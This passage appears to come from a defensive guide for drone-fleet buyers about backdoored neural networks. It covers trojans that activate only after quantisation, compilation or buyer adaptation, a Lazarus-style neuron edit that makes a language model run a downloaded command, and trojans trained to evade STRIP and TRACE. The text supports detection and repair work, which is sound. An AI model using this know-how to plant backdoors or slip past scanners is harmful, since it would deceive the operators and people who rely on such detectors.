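Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.70 and the chip uses four bits. The step is then 0.70/7, or 0.1, so a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.2. A neuron receives four inputs of 1, multiplies each by 0.26, and responds only if the total exceeds 1.1. Rounding the weights raises the total from 1.04 to 1.2, so the neuron now responds when it did not before. With eight bits the step is only about 0.0055, but a real neuron may add up thousands of products, so small rounding errors can still accumulate.

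In an honestly trained model, most rounding errors cancel out. An attacker can train a model so that they add up instead and activate a trojan that works only after rounding. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an earlier attack of this kind on classifiers of small photographs, comparing a model whose trojan depends on rounding with one that has an ordinary trojan. At 32 bits, both models classified about 83% of clean images correctly. The ordinary trojan had an attack success rate of 94.9%, while the other was inactive. At eight bits, both triggers worked more than 90% of the time. A trigger search on the 32-bit file would be unlikely to find the trigger that depends on rounding, because it doesn't work at that precision.

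Language models are vulnerable too. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), rounding alone can switch on harmful behaviour in them, with no trigger in the input. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) lists attacks that work with several widely used compression formats.

The conversion tool can also introduce the trojan. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack in which a compromised tool adds the trojan while it compresses the model. The full-precision original stays clean, so scanning it can't reveal the trojan.

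With simple rounding, a buyer can check the tool's work, because no weight should move by more than half a step. Changing 0.26 to 0.2 in the example would move the weight by 0.06, which is more than the permitted 0.05. However, some legitimate tools choose each weight's rounding direction to preserve accuracy, so a weight can normally move by almost a full step. The buyer is safer converting the model with a trusted tool, though this does not protect against weights the supplier prepared in advance.

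### What a compiler changes

A compiler turns the network into instructions for a particular chip. To save time, it merges steps and changes the order of calculations. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the compiler replaces (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds after each step, so the order can change the result. A calculator that keeps three digits gives 100 for (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. It gives 101 for 100 + (0.4 + 0.4).

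Chen and colleagues first measured these differences in ordinary networks, using three compilers on a standard processor and a graphics card. The scores of the original and compiled networks differed by less than a millionth, and their labels matched on all 100 test images for each network.

An attacker can still exploit such a difference between the original and compiled networks. Many layers turn negative values into zero, so a value just below zero in the original network is removed, but if it is just above zero in the compiled network, it is kept. Chen and colleagues trained six image classifiers to react to this and compiled them with official, unmodified compilers.

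Before compilation, the trigger worked little better than chance, and four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the networks scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the attack success rate was between 96.6% and 100% in all 36 combinations of network, compiler and processor. On clean images, the original and compiled networks gave the same label at least 99.9% of the time. A buyer who scanned the delivered file, compiled it with trustworthy software and compared the two versions on a test set would not have noticed the trojan.

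The attack can also target one kind of device. In a test with one small network, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time under the chosen combination of compiler and processor, but 10.8% under five others, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. A trojan like this could go undetected in every test on the buyer's workstation and still work on the drone. Fine-tuning weakened such trojans but didn't reliably remove them. In three networks, it lowered the attack success rate from practically 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean versions.

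Compilation can also change the output of clean models. Chen and colleagues took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and searched for images on which a model's two highest scores were nearly tied. In 31 models, they found patterns that made the compiled version give a different label from the original at least 80% of the time. These patterns are too large and artificial to paint on a real object such as a truck.

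An attacker who controls the compiler has even more freedom. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) inserted trojans during compilation, including some that don't depend on the weights. They conclude that a buyer needs to know the origin of the data, the architecture, the compiler and the hardware specification.

### Which file to test

The buyer has to test the exact file that runs on the device, but existing scanners may not work on it. Pandey and Ye trained two trojaned classifiers, one on small photographs and one on German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse found both trojans in the 32-bit models. After conversion to eight bits, it found neither, although the triggers still worked 99.8% and 99.4% of the time. Four other methods missed both trojans at every precision, so the experiment shows the effect of conversion on only one scanner.

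In the 32-bit photograph model, the reconstructed trigger for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 for all classes. In the eight-bit model, every class had a size of exactly 27.9. The smallest triggers for ten classes are unlikely to be the same size by coincidence. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding creates flat regions where the gradient gives the search no direction, so the identical sizes probably reflect a failed search rather than a clean model.

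Their four-bit test suggests a way round the problem. They rounded the weights to four-bit values but stored them as 32-bit numbers, so the models could still use their ordinary calculations, and Neural Cleanse again found the trojan in the sign model. It missed the one in the photograph model, but rounding had cut that model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. A buyer could turn a drone's compressed weights back into 32-bit numbers and scan this copy. The copy would have the rounding errors that a quantisation trojan needs, but not the changes made by the compiler. The evidence for this approach is thin because the test covered only one attack, one architecture and two models.

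For each type of chip, the buyer should therefore scan both the supplier's full-precision file and a 32-bit copy of the rounded weights, then test the compiled file on the chip itself. The on-chip test can use methods that need only the model's outputs, such as the noise queries of Meta Neural Trojan Detection, and should also include every suspicious patch from the earlier scans. The approval should cover the compiled file together with the version of the software that runs it, so a fleet with three types of chip and two software versions has six artefacts to approve.

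Some software compiles the model on the device at first startup. The device then runs the compiler's output rather than the file the buyer approved, so a compiler update can change the detector's behaviour while the model file stays the same. The buyer can avoid this by compiling the model centrally and installing the compiled version.

### A trojan that waits for the buyer to adapt the model

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted trojans that stay dormant until a buyer adapts the model by visual prompt learning. In this method, the buyer leaves the weights of the purchased network (the backbone) unchanged and trains a border of coloured pixels, called a prompt. Software adds the prompt to every image to steer the network towards the new task.

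The attacker doesn't know which border the buyer will learn. So in the experiments, a program alternated between learning a border, as a buyer would, and training the backbone to respond to the trigger when a border was present. It also trained the backbone on ordinary images to preserve its accuracy.

One task was to sort satellite images into ten kinds of land use. When the images had a small white square in the corner, an adapted ResNet-50 with the trojan labelled 96.9% of them "annual crop". An adapted clean network gave that label to 10.7% of images with the same square. The trojan also worked with other prompt designs. In a test on small photographs, a backbone prepared for a border prompt still had an attack success rate of 97.3% when the buyer learned a fixed patch instead. If fifty units adapted the same backbone in different ways, their detectors could all share one trojan.

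Yang and colleagues report that, without a prompt, the trigger produced the target label in 0.10% of images, the same as in a clean network. They also report that the trojaned ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of ordinary images on its original task but only 24.2% of images with the trigger, exactly the same as the clean network. This second result is harder to believe, because adding a white square should not make a network more accurate, and someone should repeat this part of the experiment.

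The six defences ran on models for small photographs. Three of them look for trojans and three try to remove them:

| Defence | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Missed all six models, with anomaly indices of 1.03 to 1.45 against a threshold of 2 |
| ABS | Detection | Missed all six models |
| Meta Neural Trojan Detection | Detection | 98% and 100% of its 50 classifiers flagged the two BiT models, but only 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNets |
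| NAD | Removal | Failed: in ResNet-50, attack success went from 98.7% to 99.1% and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
| CLP | Removal | Removed the trojan from the one model tested, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Removal | Left the trojan in the same model, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

According to the paper, the three detectors scanned the adapted model, in which the trigger already worked. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* instead attributes the failures to scanning before the trojan became active. Scanning again after adaptation is necessary but, given these failures, may not be enough. Yang and colleagues report no scores for clean models, so it is unclear how many false alarms Meta Neural Trojan Detection would have raised.

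A careful buyer might also have noticed the trojaned ResNet-50's unusual accuracy. On its original task, it was about four percentage points less accurate than the public version. After adaptation to satellite images, it reached 95.5%, compared with 75.7% for an adapted clean network, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. A buyer can adapt a trusted copy of the same public network for comparison and ask the supplier to explain a gap like this.

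The attack has other limits. The attacker has to know roughly what the buyer's task will be. When the attacker prepared with pictures of faces, the trigger worked 79% of the time on the photograph task, but the adapted model classified only 11.5% of clean images correctly. The buyer also has to match the old classes to the new ones as the supplier recommends. All the tests used classifiers, and Help Net Security reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

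Trojans can also depend on other forms of adaptation. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes one that the attacker conceals before delivery and that returns when the user fine-tunes the model. Ordinary trojans can survive adaptation too, as the one in the Swedish traffic-sign network did. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports on a language-model trojan triggered by input length. It still worked roughly 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

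### Fleets that learn in the field

If every drone adapts its model to its own surroundings, the buyer soon has as many models as drones. At seven minutes per scan, ODSCAN would need about a day on one graphics card to scan 200 models. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about ten clean models each time, and someone would have to investigate them before the next round of learning.

In federated learning, each device trains its copy of the model on its own images and sends only the resulting weight changes to a server. The server averages the changes from all devices and sends the new model back. This leaves one shared model to scan per round, but it also lets every device influence all the others. Pandey and Ye list federated updates as one way a trojan can enter a model.

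In a plain average over 100 drones, each drone's change to the model counts for one hundredth. A captured drone could make up for this by sending a change 100 times as large. The server can limit the size of each change, but an attacker with several drones or many training rounds may still get a trojan in gradually. If the drones also label their own training images, an opponent might be able to influence the training without capturing a drone, by choosing what to place in front of their cameras.

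Signing each update confirms which drone sent it, but doesn't make its contents safe, so the server should hold back each new shared model until the buyer has scanned and converted it like any other new version. In a security role, keeping the weights fixed in the field is simpler. The drones store images, people check the labels, and the buyer trains one new model centrally. The detector then adapts more slowly, but the buyer knows which model file the drones are running.

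Ordinary updates also need a new scan, because a scan of version 1 doesn't cover the weights in version 2. This is true whatever the rules on formal re-approval, which differ between uses. If a supplier tries to plant a trojan in each of ten updates, and each trojan has an independent 10% chance of passing the scan, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

### Keeping the approved file intact

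A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common type, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. If one bit of one weight changes, about half the bits of the hash change, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The buyer calculates the hash of the approved file once and compares it with the hash of the file on each drone.

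An attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash can defeat this check, so the buyer also signs the hash with a secret key. Each drone holds the matching public key and refuses any model without a valid signature. Microsoft is working on such signatures for models, according to the Russian news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). An old version later found to have a trojan still has a valid signature, so the signed data should include a version number and the drone should refuse to return to an earlier version.

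The program that checks the signature also needs protection. With secure boot, the chip's permanent memory contains the first program to run and a trusted key. This program checks the signature of the next program before starting it, that program checks the operating system, and so on up to the detection software and its model. If any check fails, the drone doesn't start normally.

Remote attestation lets a device prove what it has loaded. The buyer's server sends the drone a random number. A security chip in the drone signs this number together with the hashes of the programs and model that it recorded at start-up. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved list. Because the random number is new each time, an attacker can't replay an old answer. The hashes describe what the drone loaded, so they may not reveal later changes in memory. An attacker who extracts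 the secret key from a captured drone can also forge answers for that drone.

The check has to cover every file that affects the output. The attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* uses only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a language model behaves. The approved base model is unchanged, so its hash still matches.

### What a hash catches and what it misses

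Microsoft's Lazarus attack, described in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), illustrates both the value and the limits of a hash. The attack edits a few rarely active neurons in a language model so that each one forces a chosen word or piece of a word into the reply. Several edited neurons together produce a complete command.

TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test in which a researcher changed ten neurons in a model with eight billion weights and gave it a programming task. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a command to download and run an outside program.

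If someone makes such a change after approval, the hash no longer matches, however few neurons the change affects. The buyer can detect it without a trigger, test images or a scanner. But if someone made the change before the buyer calculated the hash, every drone will pass the check with the trojan in place, because a valid signature confirms only that the buyer approved this file.

To find an earlier change, the buyer needs an older copy that is still clean. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends comparing each version with its declared base model before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. As with weight analysis, the comparison can't reveal a trojan that was already in the base model.

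Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edited neurons when asked to look. Kevin Kirkwood objected in ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for this method, and that an attacker could design changes to evade it. His objection matters more when searching weights that have no clean copy for comparison than when checking a hash, which detects any change to the file.

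### Checking a device with chosen images

Sometimes the owner can send images to a device but can't read its memory. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proposed an early check for this situation. Before deployment, the owner prepares a secret set of images, called markers, whose labels are likely to change if anyone alters the model. Many lie close to the boundary between two classes. The owner records the original model's labels for the markers, later sends the markers to the device, and treats any different label as a sign of tampering.

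If each marker has an independent probability *p* of changing its label after an attack, the chance that at least one of *s* markers does so is

c = 1 − (1 − p)^s

For a 99% chance of detection, the owner needs seven markers if *p* is 0.5 and 459 if *p* is 0.01. (Le Merrer and Trédan round these down to 6 and 458.) Ordinary test images make poor markers. In one trojaned face-recognition model that they describe, accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.35%. If each image had a 2.35% chance of changing its label, the owner would need 194 images.

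Le Merrer and Trédan argue that false alarms can't occur if the model always gives the same answer to the same image. That guarantee no longer holds in a fleet with different chips, because two compiled versions of one model may disagree on a marker near a decision boundary. The owner would have to record the correct labels separately for each build, on a device known to be intact.

Missing a trojan is the greater danger. A change that affects the output only when the trigger is present does not alter any marker's label, and Lazarus comes close to this by using neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. A tampered device could also send the markers to a clean copy of the model and return that copy's answers. Markers can therefore reveal clumsy tampering or a wrong version, but reading the file or using attestation is a better check when the owner can do either.

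### Why a small effect matters in a fleet

The formula for markers also applies to a fleet, which gives an attacker many chances to succeed. Suppose a painted mark hides a truck in 5% of its encounters with a drone. Over 100 independent encounters, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. An attacker who needs only one success might settle for such an unreliable trigger, especially since scanners can be worse at finding weak trojans.

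Encounters with identical drones are seldom independent, though. If haze or the angle of the sun decides whether the mark works, it will tend to work on all the drones that pass that day or on none of them. The following cases all have an average success rate of 5%, for 100 encounters on the same day:

| When the mark works | Chance of at least one success | Chance of 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
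| Independently, in 5% of encounters | 99.4% | Practically zero |
| In 10% of encounters on half of all days, never on other days | 50% | Practically zero |
| In every encounter on one day in 20, never on other days | 5% | 5% |

In each case, the mark works in an average of five out of every hundred encounters. If encounters tend to succeed or fail together, 99.4% is an upper limit, and the true figure could be far lower. Nobody can predict it without knowing why the mark sometimes fails. The lower figure in the last row should not reassure a buyer, because on one day in 20 the whole fleet misses the truck.

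Shared errors also reduce the value of sending a second drone. If each of two drones misses a truck 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 0.25% of the time. If both run the same model and see the truck from a similar position, both may miss it close to 5% of the time. If that model has a trojan that hides the truck 94% of the time, a second drone running it adds little protection.

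### Several models in one fleet

The buyer could install different models on different drones. Suppose each approved model has a 1% chance of containing a trojan that the scan missed. If every drone runs the same model, there is a 1% chance that the whole fleet is affected. With four unrelated models, each on a quarter of the drones, that chance falls to one in 100 million, but the chance that at least one model is affected rises to 3.9%. Using several models therefore makes a complete failure less likely, but the expected share of trojaned drones is still 1%.

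Using several models instead of one can increase the expected number of trojaned drones if the buyer's testing budget stays the same. If splitting the budget among four models raises the chance of a missed trojan in each from 1% to 3%, the expected share of trojaned drones triples, and the chance that at least one model is trojaned rises to 11.5%.

Approving each model thoroughly takes a lot of computing time and testing. If training the reference models for one aerial detector takes 64 days on one graphics card, four detector designs would take more than eight months. If the fleet has three types of chip and every model has to run on all of them, the buyer also has to test 12 compiled files, compared with three for a single design.

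The models also need separate origins. Detectors from four suppliers may all be built on the same public backbone, trained on the same image collection or processed by the same compiler, and a trojan from any of these could reach all four. Before paying for variety, a buyer should ask each supplier which parent model, training data and conversion tools it used, and count models that share any of these as related.

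For most fleets, one thoroughly tested model is probably a better use of a small budget than four lightly tested ones. A second model is worth its cost where missing a truck would be serious and two drones can watch the same road. It should come from a different parent model and different data, and the buyer should mix the two models within each patrol. If each patrol runs only one model, an opponent with a single trigger can still blind every drone above one road.

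## Repair and runtime checks when the scan is inconclusive

A scan may leave the buyer in doubt. ODSCAN might reconstruct a patch that hides trucks in 55% of test images, just under its limit of 60%, or it might flag a detector that another scanner passes. The buyer can then reject the model, train a new one, repair the old one, or field it with extra checks. Since most flagged models may be clean, the buyer should know what each choice costs in that case:

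| Choice | Cost if the model was clean |
|---|---|
| Reject it | A sound detector, and the time to find and scan another |
| Train a new one | Labelled aerial images, computing time and perhaps some accuracy |
| Repair it | Some accuracy, and a new scan of the repaired file |
| Field it with checks | False alarms and extra computing on every flight |

Rejecting a sound detector costs little if another supplier sells one that is just as good.

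Training a new network from random weights gets rid of anything hidden in the old weights. The buyer has to trust the training images, though, because poisoned images would plant the trojan again. Starting from the same public parent model saves time but may bring back a trojan that was already in it.

### How repair works

The simplest repair is fine-tuning on clean, correctly labelled images. It often fails because the neurons that carry the trojan are hardly active on such images, so training barely changes their weights.

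If a scanner has reconstructed a trigger, pruning can remove the neurons that respond to it. Otherwise, pruning can remove neurons that stay inactive on clean images, but the detector may need some of these to recognize rare vehicles. Fine-pruning prunes the network, then fine-tunes it to recover lost accuracy.

Distillation can also repair a trojaned model. Reese and colleagues describe a version in which the trojaned model is the student and learns to match the teacher's attention, meaning the parts of an image that most affect the teacher's layers. This method needs only 5% of the clean training data. NAD works this way, but it failed against the BadBone trojans.

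*Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes a more drastic repair that needs no knowledge of the trigger. Suppose a classifier sorts vehicles into ten classes, and a trojan makes it label anything with a certain patch "market stall". The repair has two steps:

1. **Forgetting.** The program gives clean images random labels and trains the model on them until its accuracy falls below a set limit, perhaps close to the 10% expected from guessing. The large errors mainly change the layers near the output, which turn features such as wheels and edges into class names. The model forgets what a truck is, and ideally also that the patch means "market stall".
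2. **Recovery.** The program trains the model on a small set of correctly labelled images until its accuracy passes a second limit. The earlier layers still recognise most of the useful features, so the model relearns its task quickly. No image in this set connects the patch with "market stall", so nothing teaches the trojan again.

The buyer can measure how accuracy falls and recovers, but can't tell from this whether the trojan is gone. Part of the trojan may remain if forgetting stops too early. If forgetting goes too far, the model needs more images to recover, and a model that had no trojan loses accuracy without any benefit.

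The method also needs changes for other tasks. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) reports that researchers had to rewrite it for a network that only separates botnet traffic from ordinary traffic, where the only wrong label is the other class. An object detector has the opposite problem because it makes thousands of proposals, most of them background.

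Another TrojAI method, ETF-FT, uses a pattern called neural collapse, in which the directions that represent the classes in a large, well-trained classifier tend to become equally spaced. With three classes, they lie 120 degrees apart. The researchers found that trojans disturb this symmetry. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with random but equally spaced directions, freezes it, and fine-tunes the other layers on a few clean images, so the earlier layers have to adapt to a last layer that never contained the trojan.

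### Repairing an object detector

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* that there has been little research on repairing backdoored object detectors. They know of only one earlier method, which is specific to Faster R-CNN and requires images containing the trigger. Their own method needs only the detector and a small set of clean images.

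The program takes one object at a time and searches for pixel changes inside its bounding box that make the detector mislabel or miss it. It then trains the detector to find the object despite these changes, which may exploit some of the same weaknesses as the real trigger.

The buyer doesn't know whether the trojan relabels objects or hides them, so the search tries both and gives more weight to the one closer to success. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, and a truck scores 0.55 for "truck" and 0.05 for "bus". Hiding the truck requires lowering its "truck" score by 0.05, while relabeling it as a bus requires raising its "bus" score by 0.45. Under the paper's formulas, hiding gets 56% of the weight.

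Ordinary detector training adds up errors over all the proposals, so the error on one truck can get lost among them. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each proposal matched to the attacked object:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(τ − s)) + ln(1 + e^(r − τ))

Here *s* is the score for the correct class, *r* is the highest score for a wrong class, and τ is the detection threshold. If a truck scores 0.1 for "truck" and 0.8 for "bus", the penalty is 1.77. If training changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 1.03.

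In tests on three types of detector, the method balanced stopping the attack and finding the true objects better than methods borrowed from classifiers did. The tests used everyday photographs and images of traffic signs, so a drone buyer would need a separate trial. The method doesn't cover triggers that add false objects. It also limits how much each pixel may change, but an attacker can paint a mark that exceeds that limit.

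### How TrojAI scored repairs

A repair should stop the trojan without damaging the model, and TrojAI combined both aims in a score called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 10% and accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, Fidelity is 0.895 × 0.956, or about 0.85. A repair that stopped the trojan completely but cut accuracy to 77% would score about the same, so a buyer should ask for the ASR and accuracy figures separately.

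Reese and colleagues give these results from the image-classification repair round:

| Method | Attack success left | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

The report gives the best score as 0.94 in its text and 0.97 in its table. The lower figure fits the other numbers better. For a clean model, TrojAI set the first factor to 1, so only the loss of accuracy affected its score. If half the models were clean and both rates started near 100%, the trojaned models scored 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89, and the clean ones scored 0.98, for an average of 0.94. The same calculation gives the other two scores in the table to within 0.01.

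A program that changed nothing would score 0 on trojaned models and 1 on clean ones on this metric, or 0.5 on average. Pruning scored barely above 0.5, and it cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%.

The method with the best score leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a second network. This network reads the values that an image produces inside the model, compares them with those from 300 reference images, and corrects them if they look suspicious. It was trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 triggered images for each. A buyer with one aerial detector has no such collection. In a separate test, replacing the reference images with images from a different domain raised the remaining attack success from 18% to 29%.

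Language models were harder to repair. TrojAI replaced accuracy in the formula with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for an example method, but still left an attack success rate of 66%. Another entry cut attack success to 41% but also lowered the MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

Even a Fidelity of 0.94 doesn't show that the trojan is gone. An average attack success rate of 7% could mean that every trigger still works occasionally, or that one model in 14 is as dangerous as before. Either could be enough for an attacker who gets many chances.

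The testers could calculate Fidelity because they had the triggers. A buyer usually has only a reconstructed patch. Even if that patch stops working after the repair, the real trigger or another one may still work. These repairs come with no proof that they work, unlike the theoretical schemes for removing a trojan without finding it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

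### STRIP and conditional triggers

A buyer who deploys a doubtful model can check each image as it arrives. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early way to do this, which blends the incoming image with several others and runs the classifier on each blend. A clean model should give uncertain predictions when a picture of a truck is blended with pictures of a bus, a field and a house. If the truck picture carries a trigger for "market stall", a trojaned model may predict that label with high confidence for every blend.

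For each blend, the program calculates the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is:

H = −(y₁ · log₂ y₁ + y₂ · log₂ y₂ + …)

Each *y* is the probability that the model gives to one class. If four classes each get 25%, the entropy is 2. If one class gets 99% and the other three share the rest, it is about 0.1. The program averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the image if the average is below a set limit. The buyer can set this limit using only clean images, by measuring the average entropy of each and choosing the value that only 1% of them fall below.

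With that setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in tests on small photographs and traffic signs. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85%, contrary to the paper's claim that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept misses below 1%. STRIP also caught every image whose trigger was a faint cartoon covering the whole image, which Neural Cleanse would probably miss.

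A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for video. At 30 frames a second, it means 1,080 false alarms an hour, though many would be consecutive because neighbouring frames are alike. The added time is also a problem. With ten blends per image, the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the classifier's 4.6 on a data-centre graphics card. That classifier had about 277,000 weights, compared with 41 million in a standard Faster R-CNN.

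STRIP's main weakness is conditional triggers. If a patch works only on trucks, blending in a picture of a bus can make the image look less like a truck and switch the trojan off. The model's answers then vary as they would for a clean image. Gao and colleagues built a trojan that worked 98.2% of the time on seven chosen classes but only 19.7% and 12.4% on two others. Triggered and clean images still differed somewhat in entropy, but a buyer would need triggered examples to use the difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP is not effective against conditional triggers, which were common in TrojAI's models.

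An attacker can also train the trojaned model to give random answers on blended images. In one test, this made the entropy of clean and triggered images similar while the attack still worked 99.95% of the time. It also raised the entropy of clean images above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A buyer who knows how much entropy to expect from a clean model could notice the increase.

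### Runtime checks for detectors

STRIP measures how stable a single prediction is, but an object detector outputs a list of boxes. If a trojan makes the detector miss a truck, there is no box to measure. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still describes checks like STRIP as typical for detectors, on the grounds that a trigger's effect often survives changes to the image.

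*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for STRIP. Across several combinations of detector and image collection, STRIP's average ROC-AUC, which measures how well a check separates triggered images from clean ones, was only between 0.53 and 0.57. The paper's own check, TRACE, averaged between 0.82 and 0.91.

TRACE checks for false objects by faintly blending different backgrounds into the image. A detector's confidence in a real car changes with the background, while its confidence in a false object caused by a trigger stays unusually steady. To find hidden objects, TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions. Detectors recognise stop signs almost anywhere in an image, but their confidence in the sign drops sharply near a trigger that hides objects. If the sign covers the trigger, the hidden object may reappear.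 A drone detector that recognises only vehicles would need a different test object that it detects equally well anywhere in the frame.

At the recommended settings, TRACE uses 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting, which adds about 80 runs of the detector per image. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, the check takes 1.6 seconds, and at 30 frames a second the drone would fall 47 frames behind with each frame it checked. Dunnett and colleagues object that checks of this kind take too much computation to run on every input. A buyer could instead send selected frames to a computer on the ground, or check the recording after the flight. A check after the flight would be too late to help the crew on that flight but could still expose the trojan.

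An attacker who knows TRACE can partly evade it. When Zhang and colleagues trained trojans to do so, one that hides objects still worked 75% of the time, and TRACE's ROC-AUC against it fell to 0.58, little better than guessing. They stress that evasion weakens the attack, but an attacker may accept a 75% success rate in order to be harder to detect.

Input cleaning is meant to disable triggers without identifying which images contain them. In TrojAI, a Boston University team blurred the images because many triggers consist of fine detail. Blurring is less promising for a drone, because a painted mark that works from the air has already survived the blur of the lens and video link, and more blur could hide small vehicles. The 2025 survey also describes painting over suspicious regions before detection, which requires finding those regions first.

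### Reading a language model's internal activity

Another kind of runtime check looks inside the model. Reese and colleagues tested linear probes on 40 trojaned language models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, *z*. A program averages these lists over examples in which the trojan is active, and separately over examples in which it isn't. The probe then calculates

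score = (average with trojan active − average without) · z

A high score means the model's internal values on the new text resemble those seen when the trojan was active. Computing the score takes little time compared with running the model.

The testers tried a probe at every layer and took the best ROC-AUC for each trojan. These scores had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. For almost all the trojans, performance levelled off after the fourth layer, so a warning could come before the model produced any output. The probes did better when the attacker had trained the model to give a chosen reply immediately after the trigger (mean 0.998) than when the reply could come anywhere later (mean 0.865).

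These figures depend on examples of the trojan at work, which a buyer facing an unknown trojan doesn't have. They are also somewhat optimistic because the best layer for each trojan was picked using the test results. If a scanner finds a working trigger, the buyer could still train a probe on it to watch for attempts to use that trigger, but the probe might not respond to a different trojan in the same model.

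### Checks outside the detector

A drone also has sources of evidence other than the suspect detector. Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards because none is sufficient alone. The benefit of combining them depends on whether one trigger can defeat them all.

A second detector with a different supplier, parent model and training set is unlikely to contain the same trojan as the first. The system can run both on the same footage and alert the crew when they disagree. If each misses 10% of trucks and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of trucks (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) even without a trojan, so the crew will need a way to prioritise alerts. This check would still miss a trigger that fools both detectors, as red tarpaulins could if both training sets showed them mostly on market stalls.

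A thermal camera with its own detector can find a truck by its warm engine, even if a trigger painted on the roof hides the truck from the main camera's detector. The two detectors have to produce separate lists of objects, because a single trojan can corrupt the result if one network combines both images. If the truck has cooled to the temperature of the road, neither detector reports it, and the trigger goes unnoticed. If one supplier has planted trojans in both detectors, a pattern visible to both cameras, such as a particular spacing between two vehicles, could also set off both.

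**Tracking across frames.** Software can follow each truck and raise an alert if its box vanishes on an open road or its label changes from "truck" to "bus". This works well when a trigger takes effect partway through a flight. For example, a roof mark may become sharp enough to act as a trigger only as the drone descends. But if the mark is large enough to hide the truck from the moment it comes into view, no track starts and the software raises no alert.

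**Human confirmation.** A person who checks the image before anyone acts can reject a false truck detection or correct a wrong label. Some triggers will also deceive the person, such as a faded red cross that makes an army van look like an ambulance. Gao and colleagues point out that a trigger can pass for a natural part of the scene, like graffiti.

Checking only the boxes that the detector draws can't reveal a truck hidden from it, so someone also has to look at footage in which the detector found nothing. Suppose a hidden truck is in view for 30 seconds of an hour-long flight. A crew that inspects 60 random frames has about a 40% chance of seeing the truck, assuming they recognise it whenever it appears. Inspecting 300 frames raises the chance to 92%.

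## What military, aviation and civil rules require before fielding

Most of the scans, on-chip tests and in-flight checks available to buyers are voluntary. Several military and civil rules cover poisoned training data or tampered models, but as of December 2026 none of the main ones appears to require a search of a delivered weights file for trojans. A drone buyer who wants that search generally has to put it in the contract.

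A buyer needs to know whether each rule is binding, whether it covers poisoned data and tampered models, whether it requires a test of the weights as delivered, and whether an update triggers a new check. The answers depend heavily on what the drone is for, because an armed drone, an army surveillance drone and a police drone can run the same detector under three different sets of rules.

### Armed and unarmed drones in the United States

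The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, binds the whole department, which now also uses the name Department of War. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes "unarmed platforms" and any system that is not a weapon. The directive therefore does not cover a drone that only films a road, even if that drone uses the same detector as an armed drone that is covered.

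This boundary is unclear when one aircraft finds targets for another. Suppose an unarmed drone labels a bus as an army truck and sends its list of objects to the crew of an armed drone. The directive requires testing of the armed drone, but that may or may not include testing the unarmed drone's detector, depending on how the directive is interpreted. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs weapons, wherever it runs. Even that wider definition would exclude a detector that only reports to a crew, because a person still decides whether to attack.

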